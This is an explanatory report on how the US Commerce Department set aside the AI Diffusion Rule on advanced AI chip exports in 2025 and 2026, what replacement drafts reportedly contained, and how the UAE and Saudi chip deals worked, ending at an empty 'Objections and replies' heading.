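# The US Commerce Department's drafting of a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 to 2026

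## What the AI Diffusion Rule required and how Commerce set it aside

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that rationed exports of advanced AI chips by country, and promised to replace it. A draft replacement covering the whole world reached White House review, but Commerce withdrew it in March 2026. A narrower rule, aimed mainly at Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries' data centres, took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

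### Export licences before 2025

The United States controls exports of sensitive goods by requiring a licence, which is government permission to ship a given item to a given buyer or country, often with conditions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives this power to the president, who exercises it mainly through Commerce. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. BIS also publishes how it will treat applications. Applicants can expect approval under a "presumption of approval", unless something about the deal raises concern, and denial under a "presumption of denial".

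In October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to China. Buyers in third countries could still pass the chips on, so from November 2023 BIS extended the requirement to some 40 more countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate. BIS sorts countries into "country groups" that affect how it treats licence applications. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework*, BIS generally presumes denial for Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For other countries of concern, in Groups D:1 and D:4, it presumes approval but still requires an application.

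The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are both in Group D:4, which covers missile technology concerns. Buyers there therefore already needed a licence for Nvidia's best chips more than a year before the AI Diffusion Rule existed, and Commerce's decision to stop enforcing the rule did not remove that requirement. In most other countries, including Switzerland, Malaysia and Brazil, a data centre could buy as many chips as Nvidia would sell it without a licence, provided that no Chinese or other embargoed company was behind the purchase.

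### The rule's terms

Commerce published the rule, formally the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It was an interim final rule, so it took legal effect at once while BIS still collected public comments. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the official preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces in part. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the operative text (90 FR 4544 in the Federal Register). The rule required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement to very different degrees for three tiers of countries.

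The first tier consisted of 18 US partners, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from an Indian defence think tank, attributes their selection to their trustworthy export controls and their place in the chip supply chain. A company could import chips without limit if it and its ultimate parent were both in first-tier countries and it had signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to outsiders. BIS kept its presumption of denial for arms-embargoed countries, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. All other countries were in the second tier, about 120 of them according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. They included Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

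The rule capped the computing power each second-tier country could receive, measured in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The cap for each country was 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval of licences up to the cap and deny them beyond it.

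Buyers could obtain chips outside the national cap in two ways. A single buyer could purchase up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, which left universities and smaller firms largely unaffected. Companies that BIS had vetted as "validated end users" could buy much larger quantities, and their chips did not count against the cap.

| Limit in the second tier | TPP | Approximate H100s |
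|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country whose government has given assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One vetted company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One vetted company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The last row matters more than the headline cap, because by 2027 one vetted company could have held more than six times as many chips in a country as all the unvetted buyers there could obtain under licence. The rule thus did more to steer large projects towards companies that had accepted American conditions than to limit what a country could host. Those conditions were demanding and included US government cybersecurity standards, annual outside audits, twice-yearly reports on every chip and a ban on windows in the core server areas.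 An applicant based outside the first tier also had to explain how it would verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) quotes BIS's explanation that the company limits correspond to clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the size needed to train the most advanced models. American and other first-tier companies could obtain a broader authorisation that set no fixed number of chips but limited their location. These companies had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the first tier and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed at most 70,000 of them in the UAE.

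A second-tier government could improve these terms through an agreement with Washington. If it gave the United States assurances, BIS could raise the national cap by up to 100%. Companies based in that country could become validated end users only if the two governments had an arrangement, and BIS could revoke their status if either government ended it. Press reports about the replacement later centred on agreements with individual governments. The Biden rule already provided for such agreements, but used them to adjust limits that BIS had fixed in advance for everyone.

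The rule also introduced the first US controls on model weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training and that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. Exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country required a licence, and BIS would presume denial for any user headquartered outside the first tier. First-tier companies could still keep weights in secure facilities in most countries. The rule exempted models with published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold for control would have risen as published models improved.

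The rule restricted remote access less tightly. Validated end users needed permission from BIS to train a controlled model for a customer from outside the first tier, but not to rent out chips for running existing models.

### The dispute over the rule

BIS argued in the preamble that the most capable AI models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits from the same models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions", and it based the controls on both claims. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, identifies two more specific aims: to stop China from evading the existing controls, and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries at a time when Saudi Arabia and the UAE wanted large ones of their own. Caps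 on nearly every country make it harder to divert chips (to move them, against the terms of their export, to someone barred from having them), because a smuggler cannot just switch to a country without controls. Some of the industry agreed, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It argued in a policy submission that the rule would help preserve America's lead in computing power by keeping powerful AI infrastructure from China.

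Nvidia, whose chips the rule would have rationed, opposed it, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Oracle, which rents out computing power from data centres in many countries, also opposed the rule and warned that it would push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers. Seven Republican senators made a similar argument in an April 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Jenner & Block, they complained of "burdensome constraints on US companies" and predicted that countries would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or build their own technology.

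Critics also objected to the tiers themselves. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, had the same national cap as countries with no security ties to the United States. A government could negotiate for better terms, but the rule gave it no procedure for joining the first tier.

The prediction about Chinese chips is harder to assess. It depends on whether Chinese manufacturers could have supplied foreign buyers in quantity, and the rule never operated long enough to show what those buyers would do. The rule's drafters also expected caps to reduce smuggling, which is hard to assess because the rule operated so briefly.

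### The announcements of May 2025

On 7 May 2025, eight days before exporters had to comply, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would replace it with "a much simpler rule". BIS formally announced the rescission on 13 May in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), which repeated the critics' main points, including that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by relegating them to second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said it planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and would issue a replacement "in the future".

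Baker McKenzie pointed out in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that the announcement gave no timeline for the replacement and did not describe its intended content. Jenner & Block thought the administration might write a stricter worldwide licensing system without tiers, drop the exception for small orders, concentrate on smuggling hotspots such as Southeast Asia, or negotiate with governments one by one.

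BIS also issued three pieces of guidance the same day, which suggests that it was still concerned about the problems behind the rule. One gave exporters warning signs of diversion, such as a customer with almost no online presence or a delivery address in a residential area. In another, BIS warned that supplying chips to a foreign data centre could require a licence if the exporter knew that the centre would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The third covered Huawei's Ascend chips, the most likely substitute for Nvidia's. BIS said the chips had probably been made in violation of US export controls, and warned that anyone using them, anywhere, might be breaking American law. Commerce had accepted the argument that the rule would drive buyers to China, but it was also using other means to try to keep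 them from turning to Chinese chips.

### Why non-enforcement was not rescission

Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not finish rescinding it until November 2026. The rule remained in the regulations in the meantime, because an agency can rescind a rule only by making a new one that deletes the old text. Commerce's 13 May announcement blurred the difference between non-enforcement and rescission, describing the rescission as "announced" in the web version and "initiated" in the PDF version.

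The discrepancy comes from *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect so that Congress can vote them down. Commerce replied that it had only started a process and that how it used its enforcement staff was an internal matter.

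In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO found that Commerce had only planned to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and had taken none of the necessary steps, and that the rule was still legally in effect. But GAO considered the order not to enforce it to be a separate rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, because the order was final and suspended licensing and reporting duties for every exporter. GAO distinguished the order from cases in which an agency only changes its priorities and leaves people's legal obligations unchanged.

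GAO cannot compel an agency to act on such a decision, and BIS kept its policy of not enforcing the rule. This left exporters at legal risk. Anyone who shipped a large order of H100s to Malaysia without a licence after 15 May 2025 was still violating the regulation, even though Commerce had said it would not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients to keep checking transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to act on violations of export law. An exporter could argue that it had relied on the government's announcement, but Commerce could withdraw a non-enforcement policy more easily than it could reverse a repeal.

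The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten the paragraph of the Code of Federal Regulations that contained the 2023 licence requirement. For the most powerful chips, the Code now contained only the worldwide requirement that BIS was not enforcing. Kirkland & Ellis told clients that the older controls continued to apply, and BIS took the same position. However, BIS did not issue guidance until 31 May 2026 confirming that the 2023 requirement still covered the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the way Commerce had rolled back the AI Diffusion Rule.

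Commerce may never have meant to delete the whole AI Diffusion Rule. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the department said it intended to "rescind portions" of the rule's changes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept a few provisions and restored the earlier country-group requirements.

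## What the 2025 drafts reportedly said

Commerce published no draft of its replacement rule in 2025. Accounts of its plans came from officials' remarks and from reporters' unnamed sources, who mostly described agreements with individual governments in place of the three tiers.

### What a government-to-government agreement is

In this context, a government-to-government agreement is an understanding between the United States and another government on the terms under which companies in that country may buy American AI chips. It could set how many chips the country may have, who may use them, how their owners must secure them, and what the buyer's side will invest in the United States in return.

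Such an agreement is different from a licence, which lets a particular exporter ship specific goods to a specific buyer. If the United States and the UAE agreed on a number of chips, Nvidia would still need a licence to ship them to Abu Dhabi, because the 2023 controls require one. The officials reviewing Nvidia's application would know how many chips the two governments had accepted.

It also differs from a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and binds both countries under international law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that the UAE deal was "not a legally-binding commitment", according to Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked him to send Congress the text, with any side letters and security annexes, before BIS issued licences under it. Lutnick offered to go over it with him privately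 and said the State Department would have to decide on anything more. Congress might therefore not get to vote on such terms or receive a copy of them.

BIS sets country caps on its own, and under the AI Diffusion Rule it gave India the same basic cap as Iceland. In an agreement, the US and the other government negotiate the limit, which can depend on the other terms.

### The reports of April and May

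Some Trump officials initially wanted a smaller change, Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025. They wanted to lower the limit of about 1,700 H100s that most buyers could import without a licence. In March, Lutnick told BIS's annual conference that the administration would "try to bring export controls into those trade deals", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025). He was talking about persuading trading partners to adopt licensing rules like America's, not offering them chips in return for trade concessions, although Reuters later cited the remark in a passage about such offers.

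On 29 April, Reuters published Freifeld's *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*, in which three people familiar with the matter said that officials might abolish the tiers, but warned that the plans could change. In the fuller text carried by the Taipei Times, the sources said that a worldwide licensing system with government-to-government agreements might replace the tiers. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, said on the record that "some voices" wanted to eliminate the tiers and that such agreements were one alternative.

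Only one of the three sources gave a number, reporting that officials were considering lowering the licence-free limit from 1,700 H100s to 500. This would have mattered more under worldwide licensing than under the Biden rule, which let a German company import unlimited chips once it had signed a certificate. If every country needed a licence above 500 chips, the same company would have had to apply to BIS unless Germany had negotiated an exemption. The case for a lower limit was that buyers could abuse the existing one. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, pointed out that a company could set up several shell organisations and collect 1,700 chips through each. It proposed a limit of about 300, doubling each year for three years as chips improved.

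Bloomberg described the plans somewhat differently on 7 and 8 May. Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that a draft was "likely to focus on direct negotiations" with countries such as the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Promises of investment and wider trade and diplomatic interests could influence those deals. One of the people said officials intended to impose curbs on countries that had diverted chips to China, including Malaysia and Thailand. Officials were still discussing what to do about the Biden-era controls on model weights.

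The two reports could both be true, but they suggest systems of very different scope. Worldwide licensing would have given nearly every government a reason to seek an agreement, while negotiations with a few Gulf states and new controls on a few smuggling routes would have left most countries unaffected. Officials may not have chosen between them. Even the legal form was undecided. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) reported that the new scheme could be a regulation or an executive order. Trump was also noncommittal when asked on 7 May whether the administration would ease restrictions on the Gulf, answering "We might be doing that, yeah", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Preparing to Rescind, Replace AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*.

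### Lutnick's June testimony

Lutnick gave a fuller description on 4 June, before the Senate appropriations subcommittee that oversees Commerce's budget. Dress (2025), in *US to provide AI chips to allies with oversight, Commerce's Lutnick says*, called it the administration's most detailed plan yet, though it filled only a few sentences of a two-hour hearing. Senator Chris Coons had complained that the administration had set the AI Diffusion Rule aside without a clear replacement. Lutnick replied that allies could buy AI chips if "an approved American data center operator" ran them and the cloud service connected to the data centre was also approved and American. "So we control it while it's over there," he said. He agreed with Coons that more than half of computing power should be in the United States, and said that the UAE would have to match its purchases with investment in American data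 centres.

The spring reports had not mentioned a condition like this. It depends on who runs a data centre, whereas tiers and agreements depend on where the data centre is. Taken literally, it was also stricter towards close allies than the Biden rule, under which a French company could have bought chips and run them itself. Lutnick may not have meant this. He did not explain how an operator would win approval, how many chips it could install, or whether an ally would also need an agreement with Washington. He was also imprecise about the rule he was replacing. He recalled the Polish prime minister complaining of being in "tier three", but Poland was in tier two.

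Some members of Congress still thought the testimony outlined a rule. Representative Alford (2025) wrote to Lutnick in July that the testimony had included "key elements" of a new framework, and urged him to give exporters a stable set of rules.

### The Malaysia and Thailand draft

The next draft to reach the press was much narrower. On 4 July, Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025) reported that Commerce had drafted a rule restricting chip shipments to the two countries, to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining them through intermediaries there. The sources, again people familiar with the matter, said the rule was not final. According to the longer version in Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand*, officials planned to issue it with the formal rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule. Existing controls on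 China and more than 40 other countries would have stayed in place.

The suspicion of smuggling had some basis. Trade data showed a surge in chip shipments to Malaysia, and prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men with lying about the final destination of AI servers sent to Malaysia, which may have contained Nvidia chips. Neither fact proves that chips reached China. Oracle and other companies were building large data centres in Malaysia, which could explain the surge. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was "no evidence" of diversion, but he was speaking generally and did not mention Malaysia.

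Commerce planned to let companies based in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand without a licence for a few months after the rule was published. It also planned exemptions to protect supply chains, because many chipmakers send their products to Southeast Asia for packaging, the step in which a factory encases a chip so that it can go into a device.

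The sources called the draft "far from a comprehensive replacement". It contained no security conditions for American chips in overseas data centres, the issue that mattered most to the Gulf. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had no settled answer about who could run their data centres, who could rent computing power there or what inspections Washington would require. These questions were still open at the end of July, when Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to include "robust security guardrails" for overseas data centres in the replacement.

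Commerce did not issue the draft, most plausibly because of trade talks with China, though its reasons are uncertain. On 23 July, Lutnick said that the proper limits of export controls would be up for discussion with Chinese officials in Stockholm, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025). He also said that Washington had offered to lift its controls on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, if Beijing loosened its own export restrictions. Six days later, Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) cited two industry sources who said that the administration was debating whether to abandon the replacement. Semafor's reporters thought that doing so would give Trump more room in the China talks. A new rule against smuggling to China would have been awkward then, but neither source said that this was why Commerce held back the Malaysia and Thailand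 controls. Commerce later returned to the idea, and Morrison Foerster lists both countries among the five that the November 2026 rule added to the licence requirement.

### The case for separate agreements

One argument for country-by-country agreements is that other governments want American chips, so Washington can ask for something in return. One of Reuters' sources linked the idea to Trump's strategy of making trade deals with individual countries, and Bloomberg reported that the UAE's pledge to invest up to $1.4 trillion in the United States had already helped its case. The Carnegie analysis preferred a reformed version of the tiers, but it also recommended using chips as leverage to make the Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries.

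Washington's leverage depended on whether buyers could reject its terms and get chips elsewhere. Lutnick told Coons that China was probably making about 200,000 advanced chips a year. The reported limit for the UAE alone was 500,000 a year, more than Chinese manufacturers could have supplied. This evidence also weakens the administration's case against the Biden rule, because if Chinese chips were so scarce, caps were unlikely to drive many buyers to China in the near term. Washington probably had leverage in 2025, but it was likely to shrink as Chinese production grew.

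To win concessions, Washington also needed to be able to withhold chips. The Carnegie analysis describes a version of the strategy in which every country needs a licence by default and negotiates an exemption. In May, Commerce had instead decided not to enforce the worldwide licence requirement. Brazil and Poland could then buy chips freely in practice and had little reason to offer concessions. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were still subject to the 2023 controls, which may explain why they came first just as well as their money does.

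Supporters also argued that separate agreements could fit each country's risks and resources. The tiers did this only crudely. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, complained to Reuters that Israel and Yemen were in the same one. In a June letter to Lutnick, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), suggested that rich partners such as the UAE could invest a dollar in American infrastructure for every dollar they spend at home. He suggested that others could mine rare earths or build components to replace Chinese suppliers (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

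Much of Moolenaar's list, however, would work only as a common standard. He wanted chips that report their location, a ban on physical and remote Chinese access to the data centres, and limits set by computing power rather than chip count, because a fixed number of chips provides more computing power each year. He also wanted to stop any American cloud giant from keeping more than 49% of its advanced computing power overseas. No single agreement can enforce that last limit, because it depends on the total across all agreements. Lutnick's goal of keeping more than half of computing power in the United States has the same problem.

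Smuggling is another problem for tailored terms, because smugglers can change countries faster than governments can negotiate. After the 2023 controls covered the Middle East and Central Asia, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. According to the Carnegie analysis, controls on Malaysia and Thailand would probably move it again, perhaps to India or Latin America. The terms also may not match each country's risk, because a wealthy government can offer more investment than a poor one even if its data centres are no safer. Senate Democrats made a related complaint in May 2025, when they called the Gulf agreements and the rescission together a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls.

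The claim that agreements would be simpler than tiers is the weakest of the three. BIS had promised simplicity, but Reuters cited experts who thought removing the tiers would complicate matters, and Bloomberg warned of "dozens of separate policies" for companies to follow. Under the Biden rule, an American cloud company could obtain one authorisation for its data centres across the second tier, but with separate agreements it might have to meet different security standards in Abu Dhabi, Warsaw and New Delhi.

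The government would have had more work too. The Biden administration took months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and never reached the broader agreement it wanted with the UAE. Licences would add to the work, because Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can all review an application, and any of them can vote to deny it or attach conditions. Disputes between the agencies can in theory go as high as the president. The Carnegie analysis predicted that applying this procedure to thousands of requests without a general policy would be "a recipe for exporting nothing at all". That forecast is about a worldwide system, and is a much weaker objection to agreements with two or three Gulf states.

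Other critics objected to mixing security with trade. On 12 June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that the agency based its controls on national security and foreign policy, and denied having approved any to gain leverage in trade negotiations. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote in July that Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had since contradicted him by describing the H20 restrictions as a "negotiating chip". The H20 dispute concerned sales to China itself, so it does not show that Commerce would have traded away security terms in agreements with friendly countries. But it would have made those terms harder to defend, because a government that sees Washington bargain over its China controls has reason to treat a demand for inspections as negotiable.

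### Details missing from the 2025 reports

No news organisation published the full text of a draft in 2025, and no report established that officials had agreed on a threshold. The figure of 500 H100s came from one source, who described an option under consideration. It also remained unclear which countries would need an agreement, whether signing one would exempt a country's buyers from licences or only speed up their applications, and what would happen to the buyers' chips if either government withdrew from the agreement. Bloomberg's report on the Malaysia and Thailand draft quoted Lutnick's requirement for American operators from his testimony, not from the draft, so it is unclear whether Commerce had written the requirement into regulatory text.

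## The UAE and Saudi chip deals as the model

The UAE and Saudi deals are the best evidence of how government-to-government agreements worked in practice. In March 2026, Commerce said officials were discussing "formalizing that approach". Both deals began with announcements during President Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025. Commerce approved the first chips for an American company in the UAE that September, and the first for Emirati and Saudi companies in November.

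### The UAE agreement of May 2025

The best-known figure in the UAE deal comes from two unnamed sources, who told Reuters that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027 (Freifeld, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*). A fifth of the chips would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

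Bloomberg's sources gave the same figures. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) put G42's share over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the company. The comparison was probably with the rule's 2027 limit of 320,000 H100s for one vetted company in one country, since the national cap was far lower.

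The two governments announced their agreement on 15 May without mentioning the 500,000 figure. In Commerce's four-paragraph public summary, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States undertakes to support a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt, and both sides agree to set up a working group within 30 days. Reuters noted in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, carried by KSL, that neither the White House nor Commerce had mentioned greater access to chips. The 500,000 was therefore a reported plan rather than a public commitment. Before Trump's trip, the plan had at one point been about 100,000 chips a year, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025).

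Commerce said in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that G42 would build the campus and that the campus's computing power was for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres. These statements are hard to reconcile with a fifth of the chips going to G42, unless G42 was to be an approved provider or to hire an American operator.

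Officials had apparently not settled the security terms when the leaders met. One of Reuters' sources said a working group would later decide the security requirements and what counted as an advanced chip.

### The delay and the first licences

By July the deal had stalled. Some officials feared the chips would end up in China, and Commerce did not then plan to let G42 have any, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Mezha's *US suspends UAE deal to purchase NVIDIA chips*. In October the Journal reported a different obstacle, which was that Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its American investments first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. Both problems may have been present throughout.

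American companies got the first licences. Microsoft (2025) disclosed that Commerce had approved it in September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100 chips to the UAE, in the form of newer GB300s. That equals roughly 19,000 H100s, since an A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under Biden-era licences. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that Commerce had approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for American companies in the UAE, including Oracle, but none for G42.

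### Saudi Arabia and the November approvals

Saudi Arabia's deal started with commercial contracts. On 13 May 2025 the White House announced a $600 billion Saudi investment commitment (*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment*, 2025). According to Freifeld, the accompanying deals included large purchases of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. The main Saudi buyer was Humain, a state-backed AI company. It later advertised plans for 600,000 chips over three years (Just Security, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026). Nvidia still needed a licence to ship the chips.

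Approval came in November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and the US and Saudi Arabia concluded an AI partnership. On 19 November, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, Commerce authorised G42 and Humain each to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". This wording limits total computing power, so each company could presumably buy other chip models within the limit, though some accounts give the figure simply as 35,000 GB300s.

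For G42, this was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the reported plan. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus would need 350,000 chips, and the full campus would need 1.75 million.

Commerce named the two companies as the buyers and did not mention the American-operator requirement that Lutnick had described to senators in June. The licences may include that requirement, but Commerce did not release their text with the announcement.

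### Matching investment

The UAE promised to invest in the United States in proportion to what it received or built at home, but accounts differ on what the investment had to match. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) commits the UAE to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own. Reuters' sources had described a narrower draft, in which G42 would build a similar facility in the United States for each one in the UAE. Bloomberg reported in October that the UAE would match the value of its chip shipments dollar for dollar. Representative Moolenaar had suggested in June 2025 that a country match all its domestic spending on AI infrastructure.

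To see how much the wording matters, suppose G42 spends $1.75 billion on its 35,000 chips, at $50,000 each including servers, and another $1.25 billion on the building, power and cooling. These prices are assumptions chosen for round numbers.

| What has to match | American investment owed |
|---|---|
| Value of the chips | $1.75 billion |
| Total spending on the data centre | $3 billion |
| Size and power of the data centre | 100 megawatts, or about $3 billion at the same costs |

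Under the first version, G42 or another Emirati investor needs $4.75 billion in total to open a $3 billion data centre, and under the others it needs about $6 billion. The additional money buys the investor an American asset that may earn a return, so it is not a fee. The White House wording also allows the UAE to "finance" data centres, so a loan repaid with interest might count.

The condition also seems to cover chips that Americans own. Commerce issued the October licences to American companies, yet a US official told Bloomberg that the licences followed concrete Emirati plans for a reciprocal amount of investment. If the UAE imported 500,000 chips a year at the assumed price, it would owe $25 billion in annual investment, including $20 billion for American-owned chips.

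That is less than a fifth of what the UAE had already promised. In March 2025, two months before the AI agreement, it pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. If investments under that pledge count towards matching, the condition may have brought the United States little new money. It would still have affected where and when the money was invested, since Commerce could hold back licences until the UAE named specific projects.

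### Security conditions and remote access

Commerce said the November approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* cites people familiar with the matter who said both bilateral agreements had terms against diversion. The sources would not describe the conditions on the two companies' licences.

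More is known about Microsoft's arrangements. In April 2024, Microsoft and G42 made an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, Microsoft describes it as a binding framework between two private companies, written in consultation with the US and UAE governments. It covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and "know your customer" checks, in which a cloud provider finds out who is renting its computers and for what. An agreement like this lets a company show Commerce how it will follow the rules. Its force comes mainly from the export licence, because an exporter that breaks a licence's conditions breaks US export law.

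Customer checks matter because a Chinese company can use a chip without possessing it, by renting time in an Abu Dhabi data centre and training a model from Beijing. Guards and chip inventories do not prevent this, so the licence has to restrict customers as well. According to Verdict, Microsoft's 2024 licence for a UAE facility restricted access by people in China, the Chinese government and anyone affiliated with a China-based organisation. Just Security reports that later licences for the UAE also limited Chinese remote access, though it does not quote them. It is unclear how they treated, for example, a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese AI company.

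G42 has offered to let American officials check how its American chips are used. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot system that uses cryptography to track the work on these chips and shows in real time who is using them. If it works as described, it would address remote access better than an annual inspection. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, praised the system but called it "a voluntary framework", so G42 may be free to change or drop it.

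### The July 2026 exemption

On 10 July 2026, BIS removed the licence requirement on AI chips for selected buyers in the UAE. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), covers UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. BIS also moved the UAE from Group D:4 to A:5, a group of mostly close US allies. That move alone would have ended enforcement of the chip licence requirement for the whole country, so BIS added a provision that keeps the requirement for everyone else.

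The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. By then they must "become U.S. companies" or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define that phrase. Just Security cites reports that Emirati officials promised American investors would own most of G42.

The regulation doesn't limit the number of chips or require investment in the United States. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS said only that the UAE had "reaffirmed its commitment" to matching investments. Before July, Commerce could delay the next licence if the UAE fell behind or G42 broke a security condition. For the listed companies, it now has blunter tools, such as taking a company off the list or letting G42's approval lapse.

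General restrictions on dangerous end uses and users still apply to them. But Just Security argues that the limits on Chinese remote access lapsed along with the licences that contained them. If so, the gap lasted about four months, until the November 2026 rule restricted large-scale rental to Chinese companies everywhere.

### Objections and replies

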